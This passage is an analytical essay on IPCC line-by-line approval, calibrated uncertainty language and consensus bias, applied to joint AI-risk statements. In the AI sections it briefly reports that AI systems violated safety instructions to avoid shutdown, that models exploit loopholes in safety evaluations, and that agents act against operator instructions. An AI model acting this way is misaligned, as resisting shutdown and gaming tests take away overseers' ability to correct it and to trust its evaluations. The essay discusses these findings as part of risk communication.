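Word counts are less open to interpretation. Mach and colleagues examined nine passages from the Fifth Assessment that other writers had identified as politically sensitive. In the table, "Article 2" is the part of the 1992 UN climate convention that sets its objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

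| Summary | Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science, 2013 | Observed warming | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| | The apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| | Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Impacts, 2014 | Fundamental change in response to warming | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| | Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| | Box on Article 2 | 445 | 593 | +33% |
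| Mitigation, 2014 | Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| | International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Synthesis, 2014 | Box on Article 2 | 156 | 0 | −100% |

The median passage grew by a third, slightly more than the summaries as a whole. Governments seem to settle most sensitive points by adding qualifications and context until everyone is satisfied. But the nine passages together grew by only 3%, because the few that shrank lost so much text.

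The passage on cumulative emissions shows how a contested finding can stay in the summary. It said that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's reports, describes opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Critics complained that a figure showing the relationship focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. It was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary to win approval. The IPCC authors had heard rumours of trouble and had prepared the chapter text with such objections in mind. The approved passage was nearly twice as long as the original.

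### What disappeared in 2014

The mitigation summary did much worse the following year. The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words, and the summary lost three figures and ten panels that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. The whole text still grew by 27%, so readers could not have detected the losses from its length.

A better sign of trouble is the number of words deleted for every 100 added. It was 33 for the 2014 mitigation summary, 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, and between 7 and 17 for the other six. Both sessions were unusually tense, but Mach and colleagues could not tell whether the tension had caused the deletions. The scientists who wrote these drafts may instead have revised them so heavily beforehand that delegates arrived to find an unfamiliar text and were in a bad mood from the start.

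The deleted figures bore directly on the Paris negotiations over who should cut emissions and who should pay. Bayer and Crippa think that governments feared setting a precedent for obligations to do either. That is a self-interested reason, but the objectors also had a point, because there is no neutral way to group countries. The 1992 convention sorts them into developed and developing, while a grouping by income can put a fast-growing economy in a different group, and the choice affects who appears responsible. Developing countries had supplied few of the authors who chose the grouping, and the plenary was their best chance to challenge it.

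Even so, deleting the material was a poor way to settle a dispute over categories, because showing emissions under two groupings would have told readers more than showing none. The material remained in the chapters, but some IPCC authors believe that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter, so most ministers probably never saw it.

Governments deleted the synthesis report's box on Article 2 but, in the same year, approved a longer one in the summary on impacts. Mach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the chairs managed each session.

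### Whether authors favour their own governments

Authors make most of the revisions before the plenary, so a government could have considerable influence without speaking there. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested whether authors are more receptive to comments from the country where they work. They used about 3,640 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, excluding editorial comments and those that raised several points or referred to several passages.

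Research assistants compared the draft with the revised text to see whether the authors had acted on each comment. Each part of the summary cites the chapters it is based on, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the team responsible for addressing each comment and calculate the share of its members from the commenting country. Authors acted on 31% of comments overall, and 8% led to a deletion. They did not make the deletion Norway wanted in the sentence on carbon capture, but they agreed when India asked them to "delete the word 'potential'" from another passage.

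Governments' comments succeeded more often when more of the academics on the author team worked in their country. Each additional percentage point of such authors was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of success. The model predicts a 43% chance when no academics on the team work in the commenting country and 63% when about a third do. These levels depend on how the model is set up, so the difference between them is more informative. The estimate allows for possible differences in the general quality of governments' comments and in how readily authors change particular passages. The chance of a deletion also rose, from 4% to 8%, but that result was marginally significant and disappeared in one of the alternative models.

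A third of a team is an extreme case, since even the United States, which had the most authors on the underlying report, had 23 out of 237, or about 10%. If American academics had made up a tenth of every team, the effect would have been about 7 percentage points, or about 38 of the 540 American comments in the data. That could matter if those 38 comments were important, but it is far from controlling the text.

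Crippa and Bayer argue that academics are influenced by career concerns, since governments fill prestigious posts and decide which research to fund. They do not think that governments pressure authors, because those employed by ministries and companies, who should be easiest to pressure, showed no clear favouritism. To check their explanation, they invited all 1,201 authors from the last two assessments to take a survey, and 225 replied. Of these, 60% had joined the IPCC partly to become more visible in their field, and 26% with future appointments in mind. About half had either faced a conflict between the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or heard other authors describe one. Only 10% considered the summaries purely scientific.

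The survey also included an experiment to test whether authors favour their home governments. Authors read six invented sentences, each with an invented government comment, and decided whether to change the text. Half of the comments, chosen at random, carried the name of the author's own country. The 167 authors who completed the experiment accepted those comments about 5 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 19 who were not researchers, the gap was nearly 20 points and statistically significant, but 19 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

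Crippa and Bayer point out that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they saw. They also suggest, after the fact, that authors behaved differently because they were deciding alone and had no underlying report to justify a change. Both points are fair. The null result also fits a more innocent explanation. A country that is strong in research on energy demand, for example, will probably supply more of the authors on that subject, and its officials can consult the same experts before commenting. Its comments on energy demand may then be unusually good, or at least unusually close to how the authors already think. The statistical model accounts for how well a country comments overall, but not for whether it comments better on its specialities. This advantage would disappear in the experiment, where only the country's name varied.

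Comments from countries with many authors seem to fare better, but it is unclear whether favouritism is the reason. Either way, countries with few authors are at a disadvantage.

In their companion paper, Bayer and Crippa examine which passages governments try to change, and the results are easier to interpret. Oil-producing countries, small island states, and countries with carbon-intensive farming or high beef consumption were more active than others, and they concentrated on the passages that affected their own interests. The typical government made one comment or none on a given part of the draft, so a cluster of comments from one country is a fairly good guide to what it has at stake. The IPCC publishes the comments, so anyone can look for such clusters.

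### When no text survives

The UN Environment Programme copied the IPCC's approach for its *Global Environment Outlook*, a periodic assessment of the state of the planet. In October 2025 governments met in Nairobi to approve the summary of the seventh edition, GEO-7, but failed to agree on it. The full report, by 287 scientists, came out that December without the summary.

Governments including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran raised the main objections, which were to passages on fossil fuels, plastics and eating less meat. The United States stayed away for most of the meeting, then joined remotely to say it could not agree with most of the text. Robert Watson, one of the report's co-chairs, told the BBC that a small number of countries had "hijacked" the process.

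The objecting governments had a case, because approved summaries are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and advice to eat less meat or phase out a fuel can easily cross that line. Such advice also costs some countries more than others, and an exporter that approves such a sentence can expect others to quote it in the next negotiation. But fossil fuels and food production cause much of the damage the authors had been asked to assess, so if they had removed every passage that an exporter disliked, the summary would have misrepresented the chapters.

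Line-by-line approval can work despite strong disagreement as long as everyone would rather have a summary than none. A government that wants a summary will give way on one paragraph to keep another. A government that would be happy with no summary has nothing to gain from compromise, and the consensus rule lets it block the summary. Scientists face a similar choice, because a summary with enough deletions is worse than none. In Nairobi, the scientists still had a complete report to publish, because governments could withhold approval of the summary but could not suppress the chapters.

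### Consensus on a timetable

Governments have also failed six times since 2024 to agree on publication dates for the three main reports of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). Many governments want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's formal review of progress. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later.

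The case for waiting is partly about workload. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years. She also reports the argument that fitting the science to a political deadline would politicise it. But an envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty", because islanders needed the science to save lives.

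Countries have spent nearly three years debating the schedule, and in October 2026 delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four options. All four put the climate science report in April or May 2028, while the date for the mitigation report ranged from September 2028 to July 2029, a difference of about ten months. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so the reports on impacts and mitigation would miss it under every option. Under the faster schedules, they would still come out before the stocktake's political conclusion at the climate summit in late 2028.

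Governments put off the decision again at an online meeting in early December. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so it is probably too late to meet that date. Governments did agree on part of a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *How the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial 'precipice'* (2026) quotes Skea as calling this a "severe compromise". Without that partial budget, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had.

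More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. This is a problem for any body that treats silence as consent, because delegates who have lost their connection cannot object.

The United States may be absent for longer. In January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Its departure removes one possible veto, but also the government that commented most on the 2022 mitigation summary. If other governments approve the next summaries without American consent, a later administration will find it easier to say that the United States never agreed to them.

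### What approval is worth

Supporters value line-by-line approval mainly because it makes it hard for governments to dispute the findings afterwards. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told heads of government in 2009 that they had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. Geden et al. (2025) observe that delegates to the UN climate talks, which also run on consensus, do not usually question the approved view. Even the four governments that refused to welcome the 1.5 °C report in 2018 did not try to reopen its findings.

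Nobody can say how much of this is due to approval, since there is no second IPCC without it for comparison. The argument is still plausible, particularly for sentences that go against a government's interests. When Saudi Arabia approves a statement that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, readers can be confident that people with every reason to look for a mistake had a week to point one out and did not find one they could substantiate. The signatures of another thousand scientists would not provide that assurance.

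A missing sentence tells the reader much less. The authors may have lacked evidence or space, or a few governments may have refused to approve it. But people still treat omissions as findings. At the 2023 climate summit, the United Arab Emirates claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. *The global politics of scientific consensus* (2025) traces this claim partly to the IPCC's latest report, whose section on mitigation mentions a phase-out only once. Before arguing from what a summary leaves out, readers should check the chapters, and then the published drafts and comments.

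Vague wording is harder to spot than a deletion. De Pryck describes concerns that governments add caveats and general terms until a statement conveys little, and that they prefer language that does not identify who is responsible for emissions. Mach and colleagues' figures cannot show how common this is, because a summary gets longer whether it gains useful explanations or empty qualifications. Word counts also cannot show whether the result understates the danger overall.

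The case for approval is therefore good for the findings that remain in the summary, but weak if the summary is meant to be a complete account. Some researchers would give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments have changed less. Others would move the most political questions to bodies outside the IPCC.

A smaller reform would make more use of the footnotes that the rules already allow. A government that keeps objecting to a sentence may get it deleted, and readers of the summary never find out who objected. If sentences that the authors stood by stayed in, with the objecting governments named in footnotes, those governments would have to defend their positions in public. Their reluctance to be named suggests that many would drop their objections, but also that they would resist the reform, which would need their consensus.

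## Putting probability and disagreement into words

A minister who reads a joint document about a risk needs to know roughly how probable the danger is and how far the experts disagree before she can decide how much to give up to reduce it. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk contains neither. One signatory could put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and another at 50%, and both could sincerely call reducing the risk a global priority.

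### When vagueness does no harm

A rough calculation shows when the 500-fold difference matters. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives and a 50% chance means 4 billion. A measure that halved the risk would save 4 million lives in expectation on the first estimate and 2 billion on the second. If it did harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths, for example by taking money from hospitals, both signatories should still support it. Funding safety research and making companies report serious incidents are probably measures of this kind.

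Now suppose the measure is a long halt to AI development, which would delay medical advances and lead to 50 million deaths. The second signatory should still accept it, but the first should refuse, because it would cause more than 12 times as many deaths as it prevents. They will disagree about any measure that halves the risk but causes between 4 million and 2 billion deaths. The calculation leaves out future generations, and someone who counts them may accept an enormous number of deaths even if the risk is 0.1%. That would be a difference in values, which readers cannot learn from the signatures either.

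Vague wording about probability in a joint statement is harmless as long as the measures under discussion are cheap enough to be justified even by the lowest estimate of the risk. Once somebody proposes an expensive measure, a campaigner can support it by citing the signature of a person who would oppose it.

### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors have to be more specific. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a calibrated language with two main scales. One of them, the likelihood scale, ties seven terms to ranges of probability.

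| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors who write "likely" have not ruled out near certainty. When they know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, the guidance recommends numbers over words. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea.

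The other scale expresses confidence, or how far the authors trust a finding. They grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula connects the grades to the level, although more evidence and agreement should raise it.

Confidence in a finding is separate from the probability it states. A casino can have very high confidence that a particular roulette number is very unlikely to come up on the next spin. A geologist might call an eruption very unlikely at a volcano that hardly anyone has studied, but with low confidence. Both events are rated very unlikely, but only the geologist's finding gives a government a reason to pay for more research.

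Authors choose between the scales according to what they know. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a level of confidence. If they can work out a probability, they give a likelihood, and readers may assume that confidence is high unless told otherwise. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give neither and report only the grades for evidence and agreement. They can state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts. In every case, they have to explain in the chapter how they reached their judgement.

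The United Nations report of July 2026 includes a sentence that would benefit from this treatment. The panel's members warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A calibrated version might look like this, with gradings invented to show the form:

> In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. If companies keep giving AI agents more autonomy, it is likely (66–100%) that by the end of 2030 an agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause more than $1 billion of damage. There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether such an incident could kill a million people.

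The revised wording replaces the single word "may" with a fact, a conditional forecast and an admission of ignorance. Anyone can check the forecast in 2031, and a sceptic can reject it and still accept the laboratory results. This version would also be much harder to draft, because the panel would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe before arguing about how likely one is.

Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* criticism that authors applied calibrated language inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment, and that it remains unclear how likelihood, confidence and the grades for evidence and agreement differ. The philosopher Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that even "likely" has no single meaning. Some IPCC likelihoods come from Bayesian statistics, which yields a degree of belief in a hypothesis given the evidence. Others come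 from frequentist methods, which describe how often a procedure would give the right answer if repeated many times. Dethier concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, as scored by some method.

The scale is also badly suited to extinction, because it gives every probability below 1% the same name. The signatory who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to call it "exceptionally unlikely", and so would someone who puts it at one in a billion. Such differences hardly matter for most climate variables, but they matter a great deal for extinction, so authors need to print the number.

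### How readers take the words

Readers tend to interpret these terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the wording. One group saw only the sentences, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

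Without numbers in the sentences, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to consult the table helped only slightly. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. People also notice how precise a statement is, since participants who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

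Some of the sentences were confusing for other reasons. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a participant who missed the "not" would have given a high number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main explanation.

A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It compared the IPCC's usual practice, which gives readers the words and a separate table, with a format that always showed the numbers next to the words. The percentages below, from *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), are the shares of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range.

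| Term | IPCC's range | Words and a separate table | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

Participants in every sample read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%. Putting numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms and made interpretations more alike across languages.

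Even so, only about 40% of estimates were correct when the answer was printed in the sentence. It is hard to believe that most people misunderstand "greater than 90%". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers thought readers let their own opinions affect their answers. If so, some participants gave their own estimate of the probability instead of the one they thought the authors meant, and the experiments exaggerate how badly people misread the words. Clearer wording won't do much to help a minister who underestimates the danger because she relies on her own opinion in the same way.

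Budescu wants the IPCC to print numbers every time and to redraw the ranges to match ordinary usage, without overlaps. "Likely" might then mean 60–85%. In a reanalysis of the British and Australian answers, ranges based on American usage matched about 40% of them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of that gain is automatic, because the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow and wider ranges capture more answers. New definitions would also make it harder to compare a finding with its earlier version in a previous report. The case for printing numbers is stronger, since it adds only a few characters and loses no precision. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found a similar benefit in an online experiment with 924 participants, using the scale of the US intelligence agencies.

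More recent experiments suggest that words for probability also affect how much agreement readers see among scientists. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 481 British participants judged a scientist who described a temperature rise as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean a chance of about 20%, but 48% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to pick an "unlikely" sea-level rise from a graph, 60% chose a value that no model had produced.

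In a later experiment with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues found that "a small probability" and a plain "10–33%" both gave an impression of greater consensus than "unlikely" did. They therefore recommend positive wording, such as "a small probability". Positive wording isn't neutral, since it draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. The 802 participants were about equally concerned whichever wording they read, but in another experiment, with 873 people, a positively worded temperature projection left participants more concerned about climate change than a negatively worded one. If an assessment calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", some readers will probably conclude that experts are divided, even if every expert gave the same number.

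Almost all of this evidence comes from the public. Ministers and their officials may read more carefully, but they may also pay less attention to the exact terms. Amelung, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, argue from research on medical decisions that people act on the gist of what they read, and that experts do so even more than novices. One of the four, a former IPCC lead author, thought that the panel's long rounds of comments encourage vague statements. If they are right about gist, a summary needs both the numbers and a plain sentence about what they imply, and researchers should test both on the officials who will use them.

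### Loss of control in three texts

The main joint documents on AI all cover the danger that people will lose control of it, and they differ less in precision than you would expect from their lengths.

The 2023 sentence covers loss of control only by implication, as one possible cause of "extinction from AI", and gives no probability for it. The list of names does not show disagreement, because it omits people who objected and does not record the very different probabilities that signers had in mind.

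Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and class it as a malfunction, separate from deliberate misuse. Their list of key developments includes evidence that models exploit loopholes in safety evaluations, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". A minister cannot tell from this how likely a disaster is.

The 2026 edition also draws on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates. A scenario describes one way the future might go, usually without a probability, while a forecast gives a probability for a defined event. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three paths for AI up to 2030, all of which they call plausible. Progress could slow or stop because data or energy runs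 short, it could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

Scenarios like these are useful for finding policies worth having on all three paths, such as a requirement to report serious incidents. But a government deciding whether it needs a treaty by 2028 or by 2035 has to know how likely the third path is, and "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%. By December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, which made an early plateau look much less likely. The summary had not put odds on the three paths, so nobody can say whether they were a good prediction.

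The United Nations report has the most direct findings. The panel's members write in the executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. Researchers can check both claims. The members also say that catastrophic outcomes "may" follow and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey. Both of these statements would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 50%. The executive summary is therefore no more precise about the question that separates the two signatories than the 22-word sentence is.

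| | Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | UN panel, *Preliminary Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about loss of control | Implied by "extinction from AI" | Dangerous capabilities could escape testing | No reliable method of keeping control; violations already observed |
| Probability of catastrophe | None | None in the key developments | None in the executive summary |
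| Treatment of disagreement | None | General disclaimer; three paths to 2030 | "Broad consensus", without names or counts |

The panel had good reason not to give a number. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should not state a likelihood when evidence is limited and agreement is low. But those rules would have required the panel to print both grades. Printing "limited evidence, low agreement" beside the warning of catastrophe would have shown a minister that the evidence was thin and that experts disagreed, which "may" does not convey. Including those words would have been well within the panel's mandate, which is to document disagreement as well as consensus.

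### Ways to record dissent

The simplest way to show disagreement is to give a range. A range of 0.1% to 50% would cover both signatories' estimates, but a minister could use it to justify almost any policy. It also doesn't show how opinion is distributed, since 39 out of 40 experts might be near the bottom or near the top.

Averaging is no better when experts fall into two camps. Suppose that half of a 40-member panel puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other half at 50%. The ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.1% times 50%, is 2.2%. If the sceptics then lower their estimate to one in a million, the ordinary average stays at about 25%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.07% because it is much more sensitive to how sure the sceptics are. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of method, and it matches no member's own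 estimate.

Authors can instead describe each position and say who holds it and why. The safety report's team could do this easily, since its writers already have quite different expectations about AI. Readers would learn what evidence would change each camp's mind, which is more useful than a number for deciding what research to fund. This takes more space, and it risks false balance if a view held by two people gets as long a paragraph as one held by 38. Stating how many people hold each position mostly solves the balance problem. Naming individuals is harder, because some will tone down their opinions if an employer or a government might object.

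A minority statement goes further by letting dissenters publish their own signed text with the report, as judges do when they disagree with a ruling. They don't have to rely on people who think they are wrong to describe their view. They also have to defend it in public, which should discourage frivolous objections. But journalists may lead with the dissent however few people signed it, and an interested party needs to persuade only one member to write one. Members may also give up on a compromise sooner if they can publish separately, although this matters little if the compromise would have made the sentence meaningless.

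Structured expert elicitation gives the most information. The organisers define an event precisely, with a date, and each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. The organisers circulate the answers without names, and the experts discuss them and answer again in private. The organisers then publish all the answers, not just an average.

Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend something close to the first step. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors stay too close to figures from earlier reports. They therefore suggest that each team member write down an assessment before any discussion, and recommend formal elicitation where appropriate. They also warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding how a system works. Collecting answers privately doesn't fix that, because 40 people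 who share a mistaken theory will still give similar answers.

Elicitation takes time, and the choice of experts can determine the result in advance, as in a survey. The resulting probabilities may also look more scientific than they are. Organisers can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but someone who is good at predicting next year's AI benchmarks may have no special insight into extinction, where no one has a track record.

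Despite these drawbacks, a small version would suit the UN panel. Its 40 members could each answer five precisely worded questions before drafting the next annual report. The anonymous answers would fit on one page, and readers could see whether the panel's "broad consensus" covers one cluster of opinion or two.

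## Testing whether consensus understates or overstates a risk

If panel members privately recorded their own estimates, readers could also check whether the published text understates or overstates the danger as the members see it. Some critics have accused the IPCC of understating risks and others of overstating them, and both groups have data.

Researchers can test whether a consensus understates or overstates a risk by comparing projections with later observations, comparing a summary with the technical text behind it, or interviewing the experts separately. Observations test the whole assessment, including the research the authors relied on, but they take decades to accumulate, and nobody can use them to check a forecast of human extinction. Comparing texts is much quicker, but it reveals only what changed between them, so it misses any danger the authors left out of both. Interviews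 can uncover such dangers, although people may remember their private opinions as wiser than they were.

One wrong projection is not evidence of a bias toward understating or overstating the risk. If 90% ranges are well judged, one outcome in ten should still fall outside them, about as often above as below. Without a bias, the chance that five independent misses all fall on the same side is one in 16. Climate outcomes are rarely independent, though. A warmer ocean expands and also melts ice, so sea level, sea ice and ocean heat count as fewer than three separate tests.

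### The case for understatement

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists have a habit of "erring on the side of least drama". They mean that scientists unintentionally demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, perhaps especially when they write assessments together.

Their best evidence is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than climate models had predicted. Temperature, however, rose about as fast as the IPCC's reports from 1995 onwards had projected, and the first report, in 1990, projected too much warming. The record therefore supports a tendency to understate ice loss and sea level rise, but not warming.

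Even the sea-level evidence is weaker than it looks. IPCC (2007) estimated that natural variation might have contributed about 1 mm a year to the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would account for most of the gap. The IPCC later put the rate for 2006 to 2018 at 3.7 mm a year, so a temporary swing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Brysse and colleagues also relied on comparisons that others had chosen to make, and researchers who suspect an underestimate are more likely to look for one. Brysse and colleagues treated two of these comparisons as independent, but the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf was an author of both.

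Omissions can reveal bias in a projection before there are observations to compare it with. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and none of the IPCC's projections up to 2007 included the release of that carbon as the ground thaws. Including it could only have raised the projected warming.

Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many scenarios the scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. Both men are ozone specialists and were talking partly about what other people believed, so a private poll of the sea-level authors would have been far better evidence.

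The interviews are more useful for explaining why consensus might understate or overstate a risk. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Harris thought the attacks on Ben Santer after the Madrid meeting had made later IPCC authors more cautious in the same way.

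Brysse and colleagues doubt that fear of attack is the whole explanation, because geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs even though no industry had a stake in the answer. They also blame scientific norms. A conventional statistical test limits false alarms to 5%, but a small study that follows this rule may miss half of the real effects. That trade-off is reasonable when a false alarm would waste other researchers' time, but not when a missed effect could flood a city.

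### How the 2007 sea-level range came about

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. It added up the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers, and the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets, all of which it could model reasonably well. It could not model ice sliding faster into the sea, which satellites had recently observed at the edges of Greenland and in West Antarctica.

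Brysse and colleagues describe four ways the authors could have handled this. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with a printed warning, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound. Instead they assumed that the extra ice flow of 1993–2003 would continue unchanged, which added about 3 cm, and discussed any acceleration in the text.

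The authors' two reasons were that the published literature offered too little to go on and that there was "no consensus" on how large the effect would be. Several told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) accept that new evidence had made the ice sheet's future less certain, but they also blame how the IPCC chose people for the writing groups and how those people worked together. Oppenheimer was an IPCC author and a leading critic of the 2007 range, so the paper is partly an insider's account of his own dispute.

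The summary did warn that if ice flow increased in step with temperature, it would add 10 to 20 cm to the upper end of the range, and that larger values "cannot be excluded". The column heading in the table also stated that the range left out rapid changes in ice flow. A careful reader could therefore have avoided the mistake that many journalists then made.

### How an omission became good news

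The previous report, in 2001, had given an upper limit of 88 cm. Newspapers compared this with the new figure of 59 cm and announced that the IPCC had cut its projection. Rahmstorf, who had been in the German delegation at the approval meeting, explained the difference on the blog RealClimate (2007). The 88 cm had included 18 cm for uncertainty about ice on land. Without that, the limit was 70 cm. Ending the projection in 2095, as the new report did, lowered it to 65 cm, and using a 90% range instead of a 95% one lowered it to about 62 cm. That left only 3 cm of the apparent 29 cm fall, and the authors had told delegates that the new models gave slightly higher central estimates.

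Readers treated an unknown quantity as if it were nearly zero. The authors had left it out because they knew less about ice flow than they had thought in 2001, so their greater uncertainty produced a narrower range. The range also looked as if it had a 90% chance of containing the true value, but the authors explain in the chapter that it covers 90% of the spread in model results and that they could not assess that chance.

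The German delegation had foreseen the problem and proposed taking the 3 cm for ice flow out of the table, so that readers would know the whole subject was missing, and putting all the estimates for it in the text. Nobody supported this. One reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly enough. The delegation also tried to have the summary mention that models had underestimated past sea-level rise, which was 1.8 mm a year between 1961 and 2003 against a modelled 1.2 mm. That failed too, although the authors acknowledge in the chapter that the unexplained rise "may imply an underestimate in projections". Comparing the summary with its technical text shows that, in this case, the summary leaned towards reassurance.

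Later reports included ice flow in the main range, as the table shows. The figures cover slightly different periods, so small differences between them mean little.

| IPCC report | Upper end of main range | Period | Treatment of rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 88 cm | 2100 | Small allowance for Greenland, none for Antarctica |
| 2007 | 59 cm | 2090–2099 | Recent rate held constant; acceleration discussed in the text |
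| 2013 | 82 cm | 2081–2100 | Included in the range |
| 2021 | 101 cm | 2100 | Partly included; separate warning about unlikely extremes |

The IPCC's headline projection of sea level rise increased between 2007 and 2013 partly because the 2013 figure included rapid ice flow, which the 2007 report had estimated separately in its discussion. The estimate for ice flow itself hardly changed. Slides by the glaciologist Huybrechts put it at −1 to 17 cm in the 2007 report and 3 to 20 cm in the 2013 report. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) attributes the rest of the increase to better modelling of expansion and melting.

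The 2013 report still left the collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the seabed out of its range, but it stated that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. The 2021 report went further, warning that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It gave that figure with low confidence, but planners could now see it.

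### Summaries that lean to the severe end

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) report the opposite tendency in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*. They matched claims in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers with the corresponding claims in its technical summaries, which are longer and which governments do not approve line by line. They then matched newspaper reports with the summaries. This gave them about 114,000 pairs from all six assessments and ten large American and British news outlets.

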